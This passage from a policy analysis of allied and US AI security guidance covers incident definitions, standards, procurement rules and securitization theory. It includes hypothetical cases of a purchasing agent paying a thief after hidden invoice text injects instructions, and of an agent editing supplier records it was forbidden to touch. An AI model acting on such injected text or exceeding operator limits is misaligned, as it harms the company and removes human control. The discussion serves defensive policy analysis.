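The agency heads also want organisations to use AI in their own security work. They write that adversaries already use it and "defenders must do the same." They suggest using AI to find flaws earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster to incidents.

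This advice is hard to reconcile with the guidance on agents, in which the same agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. A model that looks for errors in a copy of the company's code fits within that limit. An agent that shuts down servers during an attack probably does not, because it needs wide access and a mistake could stop production. A security tool may also read text that an attacker wrote, which can contain a prompt injection. The signatories do not mention the earlier guidance or explain which defensive tasks are safe enough to hand over.

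Security vendors welcomed the warning. In Muncaster's report, Graeme Stewart of Check Point called for a global coalition and a guide to best practice, and Andy Ward of Absolute Security said that Britain risked "sleepwalking into deeper vulnerabilities" without AI-powered defences. Both firms would benefit if boards spent more on security, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

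### The politics of that month

In the three weeks before the statement, President Trump signed the order on classified testing of frontier models (2 June) and the memorandum on faster AI purchases by the security agencies (5 June). Berger (2026) reports in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* that the Five Eyes had also warned early in June that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as recruiters on professional networking sites, an accusation that China's foreign ministry dismissed. Berger also reports that, in the week before the statement, the US government issued export controls on Fable, the most advanced model that Anthropic offered to the public, because of concern that someone could use it for cyberattacks on the United States.

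The US government was therefore restricting access to a leading model while its cyber agencies urged companies to adopt AI. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to give defenders capable models before attackers get them. But a company in an allied country could lose access to a tool its own government recommends, unless the controls exempt the company.

The Financial Times, which Berger quotes, objected that the agencies were in effect describing "an arms race between targets and adversaries" without making clear what Western governments were doing. The five actions are indeed nearly all tasks for the organisations under attack. New Zealand's cyber centre, NCSC NZ, partly answered the objection in its own release, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. It said it was using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks, and was helping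 government agencies consider security when they buy digital systems. Catriona Robinson, who heads the centre, also told organisations to expect a significant rise in flaws, incidents and disruption to business. The statement does not mention another government contribution, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the American order of 2 June provides for.

Berger adds that civil libertarians worry governments could turn AI tools for detecting intruders against journalists, dissidents and domestic critics. The statement is about protecting networks and does not propose surveillance of the public. However, software that looks for "unusual behaviour" on a network also records what ordinary users do, and the agency heads do not mention any limits on how those records can be used.

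### When the AI system causes the incident

The second publication is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), dated October. It followed unauthorised actions by AI agents in company tests. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence wrote it with CISA and the NSA's center, under its new name. The NSA (2026) announced that these bodies "and others" were releasing it, but the document lists only the three American bodies as authors. According to ExecutiveGov, a task group in NIST's AI consortium commented on the text.

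The ten practices are voluntary and are primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. The NSA went further in its announcement and encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, but a small firm with an off-the-shelf chatbot could carry out little of what they recommend.

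A lawyers' analysis in the National Law Review calls the publication the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI. That overlooks the allied guidance on agents from the spring. What is new in October is the definition of an "SI control incident", which has three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", so neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them.
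- The actions violate a policy or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in control. The policy may be implicit.

A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which somebody or something endangers a system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the danger. An event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. Control incidents can also occur outside computer security, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission.

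### Actions that an attacker induces

The agencies do not count actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as control incidents, because they treat an attacker's commands as instructions. In the earlier example, hidden text in an invoice made a purchasing agent send $38,000 to a thief, which is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. It would be a control incident if nobody had tampered with the invoice and the agent had changed the supplier's account number to clear a backlog of failed payments, even though the company had forbidden it to edit supplier records.

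There is good reason to separate injections from control incidents, because they require different responses. After an injection, the company has to find the attacker and block the route the injected text took, while after a control incident it has to find out why the agent broke its limits, which may be because of its goal or its training. Mixing the two would also make it harder to learn how often agents depart from their instructions on their own.

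Investigators often need to know an event's cause to classify it, but they are still looking for that cause. A changed account number looks the same in the supplier records whatever caused the change. A backdoor is even harder to rule out, because a company that licenses a model usually cannot inspect the training data.

The NSA's announcement gives a shorter definition, in which a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". This definition does not make this distinction, so it covers the payment to the thief, which the company did not intend. A company that has read only the announcement could therefore report an injection as a control incident.

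In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company executive, objects that the definition leaves out attacker-induced actions and victims outside the company. The practices do ask companies to notify outsiders whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. But Parnes has a point about the definition, which depends on the operator's limits and not on the harm. If an operator sets loose limits, its agents can do more damage before anything counts as an incident. Including implicit policies reduces this problem but leaves more room for dispute afterwards.

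### Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA

The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, such as those to CISA and the police, and then to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST's center and the NSA's. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because describing only the damaged system would omit what is new about the event.

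NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop it held in May, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments learn from one another continuously. Incident reporting is formal notice to a government authority. The October scheme falls between the two, because its reports go to government bodies but are voluntary.

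A voluntary scheme can collect useful cases without showing how common they are. If one developer reports twelve incidents and another reports none, the first may have less reliable agents or may be more honest. Making the NSA a recipient also revives the concern about its two missions. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help the NSA warn other companies, but also help the agency's own hackers.

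### NIST's plan for two kinds of incident

The October definition is part of a larger effort. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to work AI into the standards that incident response teams use. More than 400 people attended the May workshop on the subject, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting Internal Report 8621 on 2 November.

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is "the object" of an attack, as when someone poisons its data or steals the model. In the second, AI is "the subject" and its misuse or malfunction causes harm, as when a criminal uses a model to help make a biological weapon or a model hallucinates.

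NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, along these lines. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The table applies this division to the purchasing agent, but NIST has not classified these cases itself.

| Event | Role of the AI system | Likely guidance |
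|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a thief | Target | Part A |
| The agent edits forbidden records without any attacker | Source | Part B, or the October practices if it happens in a test |
| The agent misreads an invoice and pays too much | Source | Part B |
| A dishonest employee uses the agent to write fake invoices | Tool | Part B, or Part A if the employee evades a safeguard |

The last case is uncertain because it depends on the provider's rules. Sean McGregor, who studies AI incidents, argued in his workshop paper *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) that misuse of a hosted model becomes a security incident if the model was not supposed to fulfil the request. A provider that forbids more uses will therefore record more security incidents, even if its customers behave no worse than other providers' customers.

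Because of the division, attacks on AI will also probably get detailed guidance first. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's existing guide already covers incidents in which AI is the victim or target. Part A can therefore extend a working system, whereas Part B needs a new definition of harm. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST could limit that definition to national security and public safety. Under that limit, if an insurer's faulty model rejected customers' honest claims, the malfunction would probably be neither a security incident nor a harm that the guide covers.

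It would also need people from outside the security team who know the work the model does. If NIST publishes only Part A, companies will have a detailed procedure for a stolen model but may have to improvise when a secure one causes an accident. NIST has set no deadline for either part, and the last two editions of its guide appeared in 2012 and 2025.

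## How voluntary advice reaches standards, laws and contracts

The joint documents are not binding, but a standards body, a legislature or a customer can turn a recommendation into a requirement. This happened to the November 2023 guidelines in Britain and then in Europe, and the wording makes it easy to trace. The influence is harder to trace in the United States, where the most relevant law refers to NIST's publications rather than the allied guidance.

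### From "should" to "shall"

The November 2023 guidelines recommend that AI providers "compute and share cryptographic hashes and/or signatures" of model files and datasets so that customers can check that nobody has altered them. The UK government based a draft code on the guidelines and published it in May 2024 in *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. It published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, in January 2025. It then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, and most of the code's text reappears in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

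| Text | What developers do about hashes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | They "compute and share" hashes, signatures or both for model files and datasets | Advice |
| British draft, May 2024 | They "should" document security information, such as hashes or signatures | Recommendation in a proposed voluntary code |
| British code, January 2025 | They "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components they make available to others | Requirement of a voluntary code |
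| European standard, December 2025 | The same sentence as in the British code | Requirement for anyone who claims to meet the standard |

The UK government therefore changed "should" to "shall" before ETSI published anything. The change has limited effect because the government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". Developers may ignore the code, but those that claim to follow it must publish hashes.

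The recommendation also became narrower as it became stricter. The final sentence no longer mentions datasets or signatures, so a developer can meet the requirement with a hash alone, which offers less protection than a signature.

Other recommendations became weaker. In the draft, organisations that run AI systems "shall" be able to restore them to a known good state after an attack. The final code changed this to "should", although it requires a tested recovery plan. It also omits the draft's recommendation to have an alternative ready for critical systems, an idea from the 2023 guidelines.

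The government made these changes after a public consultation, which drew 123 responses, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Eighty percent of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a standard, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures cover only people who chose to reply, and supporting a principle is much easier than following it.

### What a European standard adds

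ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body. ETSI's deadlines apply to standards bodies and do not oblige any company to follow the standard.

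The Estonian catalogue lists no European directive or regulation linked to the standard. ETSI explains how its categories of company relate to those in the EU's AI Act, but does not claim that meeting the standard satisfies the act. Lawmakers could link the two later.

For now, customers are more likely than lawmakers to make the standard binding. An insurer that rents a language model can cite the standard by number in the contract, and ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms. The November 2023 guidelines would be much harder to use this way because they describe good practice without marking which parts are compulsory.

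A company that adopts the standard must also investigate its suppliers, but only "should" ensure that they follow the standard too. The insurer would therefore have to examine the developer of its model, but could still buy from a developer that refused to comply. The insurer's own customers might then ask it the same questions.

An assessor can easily check some of the requirements, such as publishing a hash, but others are almost impossible to satisfy in full. Under one provision, developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. These attacks include prompt injection, which no known defence fully prevents. ETSI concedes elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor must therefore decide how much resistance is enough, and assessors may well disagree.

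### The American route through NIST

CISA's performance goals, the list of minimum precautions that the NSA cited repeatedly in April 2024, are also voluntary. The NCSC and its partners recommended them as further reading in November 2023, describing them as protections that every operator of critical infrastructure should have. A waterworks that has carried out the goals has therefore followed part of the AI guidance, even if it has not read that guidance. The goals give companies a familiar place to start, but they do not make the AI advice any more binding.

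NIST has been adapting two of its general cybersecurity publications to AI. The first is its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what equipment it owns. A "profile" of the framework shows which results matter most for a particular technology. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of an AI profile, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

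The other publication is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use for their own systems. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. The catalogue already includes least privilege, for example, and an overlay could explain that a purchasing agent should therefore have no right to change a supplier's bank account.

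The overlays could have more practical effect than the profile, because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue and can pass its controls on to contractors. But similar wording in the overlays and the allied guidance would be weak evidence that the guidance had influenced NIST. The agencies behind the 2023 guidelines aligned them closely with NIST's framework for secure software development, so an American rule that resembles the guidelines may also derive from that framework.

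### The defense act for fiscal 2026

Congress included two provisions on AI security in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Neither mentions the joint guidance or the AI Security Center.

The first provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Defense Department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to introduce a policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers. It must also adopt "industry-recognized frameworks", so the department can choose the allied guidance, NIST's work or something else.

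Congress also wanted a report by 31 August on how well the department's current practices work, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published three weeks before the deadline, predicted that the report would matter far beyond the Pentagon. This is plausible because the department has to identify any new powers or laws it needs, so the report could lead to further requirements.

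Section 1513, which deals with suppliers, is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It provides for advice to become binding in steps:

1. The department writes a security framework for the AI it acquires, drawing as far as feasible on existing documents such as NIST's 800 series.
2. It changes its purchasing rules, or takes similar action, so that suppliers have to follow the framework.
3. The requirements then apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI under an agreement with the department.

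Congress set a 180-day deadline for a progress report but none for the framework itself. The framework must cover insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. Those rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The NSA's director is responsible for the security of national security systems, so the center's advice could enter the framework through these rules, even though Congress did not name the center. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow down AI.

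The section would probably not apply to the maker of hydraulic parts, because the law covers only AI that the department acquires, and the company uses its language model to answer its own engineers' questions. If the company sold the Army a repair assistant based on the same model, the rules would apply to the assistant. The April 2024 guidance covers defense companies' internal AI, which the new law largely leaves out. Other contract terms may still require the company to protect its drawings.

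Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* that it "directly advocated" for a provision on AI procurement, apparently section 1513, so the idea for the provision may not have come from the NSA's guidance. The guidance could still have influenced it, since the group's staff or congressional aides may have read the guidance.

### A certification programme on hold

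Congress wants the department to build the framework as an extension of its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC requires defense suppliers to show that they protect the government's information, in some cases by hiring an outside assessor.

The department paused the next phase of outside assessments in July 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that on 3 September it instructed contracting officers to remove requirements for such assessments from contracts. The basic security duties remain. The department cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor. If the 400-employee hydraulics company counted as small, that would be almost $1,500 per employee, before the cost of any extra rules for AI.

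Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the review of the programme had shown that "compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment only describes a company on one day. The criticism is fair, and it applies even more to AI, because a model's behaviour can change with every update. But without outside assessments, the department has to rely more on what suppliers say about themselves, and a company under pressure to win a contract may overrate its own security.

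### How lawyers turn documents into tasks

Law firms often tell companies what a new document means for them before any official does. Davis Wright Tremaine explained both the 2023 guidelines and the May 2025 data sheet to its clients. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) appeared less than three weeks after the defense act became law, before the framework it describes existed.

Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* gives a commercial reason to start early. When the department introduced earlier security rules, some companies accepted the contract terms without doing the work needed to comply, while others invested early and gained an advantage over competitors. Freshfields expects the same with AI. The argument is reasonable, although law firms sell compliance advice and benefit when clients feel they must hurry. A supplier preparing before the framework exists has to use documents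 already available, and the joint guidance is an obvious choice.

A contract clause makes the tasks more specific. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued one for language models on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and government data go into or come out of the model.

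Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors to check whether the clause applies to each order. Where it does, the article recommends changing supplier agreements so that subcontractors accept the same duties and pass on the necessary information. The clause uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define which subcontractors it covers.

Suppose a software company builds an assistant for a federal agency on a model it rents from a developer. The company is responsible for meeting the clause even though it does not control the model, so it needs the developer to promise by contract to report incidents and changes to the model. If the developer refuses, the company has to accept the risk, find another model or give up the sale. The clause gives the developer's customers a stronger reason to ask for that promise, but no more bargaining power.

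### Do organisations follow the advice?

Before publishing its draft code, the UK government commissioned a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they did. Among those without such practices, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and another 14% had not considered such practices or did not know enough about them.

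The survey also raises doubts about whether customers will press suppliers for better security. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% of respondents said no and 33% were unsure. A developer has little commercial reason to publish hashes or signatures if almost three-quarters of its potential customers would not ask for them.

The survey came before the code and the European standard, so it is only a baseline for measuring their effect. Businesses without AI-specific practices may still have good general security. The government said it intended to monitor how many organisations adopted the code and whether it worked.

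Even a large increase since then would not show that the guidance had caused it. An insurer might have introduced access limits for its AI after an accident, at a customer's request, or because its software supplier changed the default settings. The increase also would not show that the measures had prevented attacks. The ministerial statement to the UK Parliament only predicted that the code and standard would help reduce the number and impact of successful attacks.

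An experiment could separate these questions. Researchers could recruit companies that use AI, give a randomly chosen half free help in carrying out the joint guidance, and give the other half the same help a year later. Assessors who did not know which companies had received help would then check specific measures, such as whether an agent can change bank details without approval. A third group could receive help only with CISA's general performance goals, to test whether advice written for AI adds anything.

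Counting reported incidents would be misleading, because companies with better logs notice more attacks. The researchers should also carry out harmless test attacks, with the companies' consent, and compare how often the attacks succeed.

The number of companies a study needs depends on the question. If the help raised the share of companies with a certain measure from 40% to 50%, a study with about 390 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. If the help instead reduced the share of companies suffering a serious AI incident each year from 10% to 7%, the same chance of detection would require about 1,350 companies in each group, even if researchers could count every incident accurately. A government could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether its advice changes what companies do, but would need a much larger study to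 learn whether it makes them safer.

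## Does routine advice turn AI into a security issue?

If intelligence agencies keep publishing advice on AI, companies and governments may come to treat AI as a matter for security staff, even where the advice prevents no attacks. Scholars of securitization disagree about whether that is enough to make AI a security issue, or whether someone first has to declare an emergency.

### Eight documents side by side

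The table compares the main joint documents by what the agencies take AI to be, which threats they have in mind, who they say should act and what they leave out.

| Document | What AI is | Main threats | Who should act | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, development | Asset to guard | Outside attackers | Companies that build AI | Which uses are appropriate |
| January 2024, use | Unreliable component | Manipulated inputs, false answers, privacy leaks | Medium-sized and large users | A complete list of threats |
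| April 2024, deployment | Asset to guard | Theft, tampering | Organisations that run someone else's model | Firms that only subscribe to AI |
| May 2025, data | Asset, and only as reliable as its data | Poisoning, bad suppliers, drift | Organisations that use AI daily | Unfairness in accurate records |
| December 2025, industrial control | Unreliable component | Bad advice, drift, lost skills | Infrastructure operators | Fairness, harmful content |
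| April 2026, agents | Actor to supervise | Excessive access, hijacking, misbehaviour | Developers, vendors, operators | Who is legally responsible |
| June 2026, leaders' statement | Tool for attackers and defenders | Faster attacks | Boards and executives | Evidence for the timeline |
| October 2026, incidents | Source of incidents | Agents that exceed their limits unprompted | Organisations that train or test capable agents | Actions that an attacker induces |

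In 2023 and early 2024, the agencies mostly wanted to protect AI from people. By December 2025, they wanted to protect waterworks and power stations from AI's mistakes. A few months later they called for people to supervise agents, and by October 2026 they considered that an agent could cause an incident with no attacker involved.

Some of this shift only reflects the choice of subjects. Advice on storing model weights will naturally treat AI as an asset, and advice on agents will almost inevitably treat them as actors. Agents were also much less common in 2023. Following one topic, such as human oversight, through several documents gives a fairer comparison. In April 2024 the NSA recommended a "human-in-the-loop as a failsafe" to make systems more reliable and efficient and to support the steady release of new versions. In December 2025 the agencies made humans responsible for physical safety,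 and in April 2026 they called for a person to approve any high-impact action. Under the October 2026 definition, an agent causes an incident if it takes significant action against a rule meant to keep humans in control. The agencies' view does seem to have changed, since they first recommended human oversight to help AI run smoothly and later treated it as something to protect from AI.

The pattern is uneven, though, and the agencies have added new views of AI without giving up the old ones. Australia and its partners were writing about false answers in January 2024, three months before the NSA concentrated on theft. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI went back to treating AI as an asset, in an advisory accusing "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" of copying American models. The NSA's 2026 sheet on "cyber hygiene" hardly concerns the security of AI. According to ExecutiveGov's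 *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), it is about attackers who use AI to automate each stage of a break-in, and the network they attack may contain no AI. A later NSA sheet on industrial equipment covers both the new weak points that AI gives plants and the speed it gives attackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

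Most of the intended readers have either the means or a strong motive to improve an AI system, but few have both. The October 2026 practices come closest to addressing readers with both, because a company that trains its own agents can also retrain them. Even then, the damage may fall on people outside the company, which would weaken its motive.

### Declaring an emergency

The idea of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. Its best-known version appears in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. The book treats security as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. A speaker declares that something valuable, the "referent object", faces a threat to its existence and needs urgent protection. Historically, the referent object was the state or the nation. The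 declaration succeeds if it can "make an audience tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed" (quoted in Hansen and Nissenbaum, *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, 2009).

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) places public issues on a scale. At one end, the state takes no interest in an issue. In the middle, the issue is part of normal politics, with debates and budgets. At the far end, it is a security issue, which governments handle faster and sometimes outside the usual rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum adjust the lower end because the state regulates almost everything a little. For them, an issue is not yet political if it gets no special attention from politicians or the media and people settle it by "consensual and technical measures".

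On this theory, a document that securitizes AI should contain a claim that something's survival is threatened, a demand for speed and a request to set rules aside. The leaders' statement of June 2026 is the best candidate. Its signatories have the authority to make such a declaration, and its timeline of months instead of years is a demand for speed.

But the Five Eyes cyber security agencies do not say that anyone's survival is at stake. The worst outcomes they mention are "growing operational and strategic disadvantage" and "major operational and financial crises". They mainly want to protect business continuity, market confidence and the trust of customers and investors. "Our people" and "our future" appear only in the last sentence of the document, and "national security" appears only in the NSA's name.

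The guidance also doesn't call for breaking any rules. A board that follows it spends more on security and installs fixes sooner. The closest it comes to suspending a rule is a request to reassess "long-standing trade-offs", which probably means habits such as leaving a machine unpatched to keep production running.

The audience also matters, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote for businesses, infrastructure operators and government, without listing the general public. Executives can approve a budget but cannot exempt a government from the law. The warning did reach security professionals, since Muncaster began a trade-press report with the forecast. That coverage does not show that they consented to emergency measures. By the 1998 standard, the statement is at most an incomplete attempt at securitization.

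The April 2024 document falls far short of turning AI into a security issue. The NSA and its partners write that rapid adoption can make AI systems "highly valuable targets for malicious cyber actors". They then ask organisations to "consider" the best practices and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Such advice belongs at the technical end of Hansen and Nissenbaum's scale.

### Computer security plus securitization

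Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered computer security and noted the Pentagon's warnings of catastrophic hacking, but dismissed the case because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Eleven years later, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought events had made that judgement out of date. By then, President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure, President Bush had published a national strategy for cyberspace, and Estonia had a NATO-backed cyber defence centre. Some scholars still doubt that cyber security needs its own place in the theory.

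Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as "computer security" plus "securitization". Computer scientists want programs with few serious bugs and systems that are hard to break into, but that goal alone does not create a security issue in the political sense. A technical fault becomes one when someone connects the network to a larger group, such as the state, society or the economy. For example, a minister might describe a failed server as an attack on the country.

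Hansen and Nissenbaum cite a 1991 report by an American board of computer experts, who wrote that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. No major attack had happened yet, but the experts thought that "our luck will soon run out" and complained that most people did not understand the danger. The June 2026 statement similarly presents disaster as always about to happen and its audience as too slow. But it lacks what Hansen and Nissenbaum call hypersecuritization, the long chain of catastrophes in which one failure brings down power, transport, banks and the armed forces.

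Their main case shows that a declaration can also succeed in part. In 2007 attackers disabled the websites of Estonia's president, parliament and two largest banks after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Estonia's defence minister called it "a national security situation", and newspapers wrote of the first war in cyberspace. NATO declined to treat the attacks as military but sent experts and later adopted a cyber defence policy. Estonian officials had named Russia as a suspected enemy and claimed their country's independence was at stake. The agency heads of June 2026 claimed much less, so one would expect a weaker response.

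Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe a quieter process, technification, in which someone presents an issue as one that only experts can solve and assumes that the technology serves a goal nobody could object to. The political choices are still there, but outsiders no longer see anything to argue about. If this is happening to AI, the documents should describe disputed choices in technical terms.

The guidance does present some contested questions as technical ones. In May 2025 the agencies defined bias as systematic inaccuracy, which turns an argument about fairness into a measurement problem. Under the April 2024 guidance, organisations should keep AI within their own "risk tolerance". That sounds neutral, but if an insurer tolerates a 5% rate of wrongly rejected claims, its customers bear the losses. The advice to train users to "minimize the risk of human error" fits another of Hansen and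 Nissenbaum's observations, that cyber security turns ordinary people into both partners and liabilities.

Other passages do not fit. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies insist that cyber risk can no longer be treated as "a purely technical issue". In their guidance on industrial equipment and on agents, they ask whether an organisation needs AI at all, which leaves room for debate. However, they leave these decisions to boards and owners, who are outside the "ordinary public sphere" that the Copenhagen School prefers as the alternative to security.

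Hansen and Nissenbaum warn that when experts take over an issue, it may look as if it has returned to normal politics, even though citizens have no more say than before. The mild tone of the April 2024 advice is therefore weak evidence that AI is still open to political argument. People's constant arguments about AI outside these documents are better evidence. In the poll reported by the Hindustan Times, most respondents wanted stricter safeguards, which does not suggest that the public has left the matter to experts.

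### What all eight documents leave out

Most of the omissions in the table concern a single document. Some subjects get little or no attention in any of them:

- The agencies' own use of AI. The eight documents do not explain how the signatories use AI for spying or hacking, or how they decide which weaknesses in AI to keep secret.
- People on the receiving end. Someone whose insurance claim a model wrongly rejects has no part in the process and no way to object.
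- Forbidden uses. The agencies advise against language models for safety decisions in plants and against agents for sensitive tasks, but they rule out no use completely.
- Costs and liability. They do not settle who should pay for the measures or compensate victims when the measures fail.
- Proof. They cite little evidence on how much each measure reduces successful attacks, and set no general standard for a system that is safe enough to use.

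These gaps would be a sign of technification on Hansen and Nissenbaum's account, but they could also exist because each public body stays within its remit. Security agencies have no authority over insurance law, and legislators, courts and regulators can deal with liability and fairness. The NSA refers readers of the May 2025 data sheet to NIST's framework for AI risks, which covers more than computer security.

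The more ordinary explanation accounts for four of the five gaps, but not for the one about the agencies' own hacking, because only the agencies can explain that hacking.

### The daily work of security professionals

Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans think the search for dramatic declarations misses most of how issues become security matters. In a 2002 article on immigration, Bigo argued that security professionals such as police officers and border officials can make migration a security matter by the way they handle it every day, without a speech by a minister. Huysmans argued in *What's in an act?* (2011) that practices and devices which seem to be "banal, little security nothings" have largely displaced politically important speech acts. He also objected that the Copenhagen School's theory is elitist because it gives the decisive role to those who already hold sovereign power.

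If they are right, the April 2024 document is a more important test case than the June 2026 statement. One would expect small changes in who handles AI, what they record and which problems they count as security problems.

The documents recommend many such changes. In April 2024, besides putting the head of cybersecurity in charge of AI security, the agencies recommended that any department outside IT that runs its own AI check with the IT service that the installation meets IT standards. They also recommended logging inputs, outputs and errors. For the maker of hydraulic parts, such a log is both a security measure and a record of every question its engineers asked. In a later essay, *Democratic curiosity in times of surveillance*, Huysmans looks for political power in such things, which people have "rendered trivial", and in the scattered disputes they cause. An engineer's objection to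 the log would be one such dispute.

The May 2025 data sheet extends the idea of security furthest. The NSA and its partners write that good data management must keep out accidental duplicates as well as "malicious, unwanted, and unauthorized content." They take their definition of data security from a dictionary of the US intelligence community, so an insurer that follows the sheet sorts its old claims using a definition written for intelligence agencies.

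This is weaker support for Bigo and Huysmans than it sounds, because the definition covers protection against unauthorised access, use, modification and destruction. The computer experts of 1991 defined security in nearly the same way, as protection against "unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction of data". The intelligence community seems to have adopted an ordinary definition, which companies are now getting back.

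If a dramatic warning and a boring checklist are both evidence of securitization, it is hard to imagine a document that would be evidence against it. Bigo and Huysmans therefore need evidence about what people do with the advice. The little nothings have had political effects if security staff gain a veto over new AI projects or an employer uses the logs to discipline engineers, but not if the company only changes some passwords.

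### Risks and enemies

The agencies may instead be doing something that resembles securitization but works differently. Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) distinguishes fighting threats from managing risks. Fighting a threat means stopping whatever directly causes harm, as in arresting an arsonist, while managing a risk means changing the conditions that make harm possible, as in fitting smoke alarms. Corry is responding to scholars who think risk has become the new security. On their view, governments make exceptional measures permanent and use them against merely hypothetical dangers.

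Corry's distinction suits the joint documents better than the 1998 theory does, because none of them offers the prospect of defeating an enemy and returning to normal. The April 2024 document hardly discusses who the attackers are. It tells organisations to assume that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred" and to limit the damage. The May 2025 sheet calls for "ongoing" risk assessments, with no point at which the danger is over. In June 2026 the agency heads wrote that "breaches will occur".

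The NSA divides its publications into advisories and information sheets along nearly the same line. The September 2026 advisory on copying names an adversary and a direct cause of harm, so in Corry's terms it is about a threat. More advisories of this kind from the agencies, and fewer information sheets, would suggest that AI was becoming a security issue in the older sense.

Even when the agencies describe a particular attack, they tend to recommend risk-management measures. In August 2026 they warned that attackers had used AI-written scripts to explore Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies recommended security fixes, fewer internet connections and stronger access controls, and ExecutiveGov notes how much these overlap with the NSA's general hygiene advice.

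The scholars Corry answers would still worry that these measures will become permanent, because measures against a risk have no natural end. That worry is serious when a government detains people without trial, but weaker here because least privilege and backups were never exceptional. Monitoring is more concerning, since a company might accept detailed logs of its employees' questions during an attack and then keep them forever.

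Alarm and routine may work together. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) argues that public debate about climate change is full of apocalyptic images but rarely leads to exceptional measures. Instead, the images legitimize everyday risk management, which depends on them. The June 2026 statement fits this pattern well, since it begins with a transformation that is months away and ends with patching.

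The order of events fits less well. The NSA published its routine advice in April 2024, more than two years before the statement, so the advice cannot have depended on it. The advice may instead have depended on an earlier alarm, the Bletchley Park summit that preceded the November 2023 guidelines. Worry about frontier AI plausibly drew attention to advice on much simpler systems, but the timing alone does not prove it.

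### The case that nothing exceptional has happened

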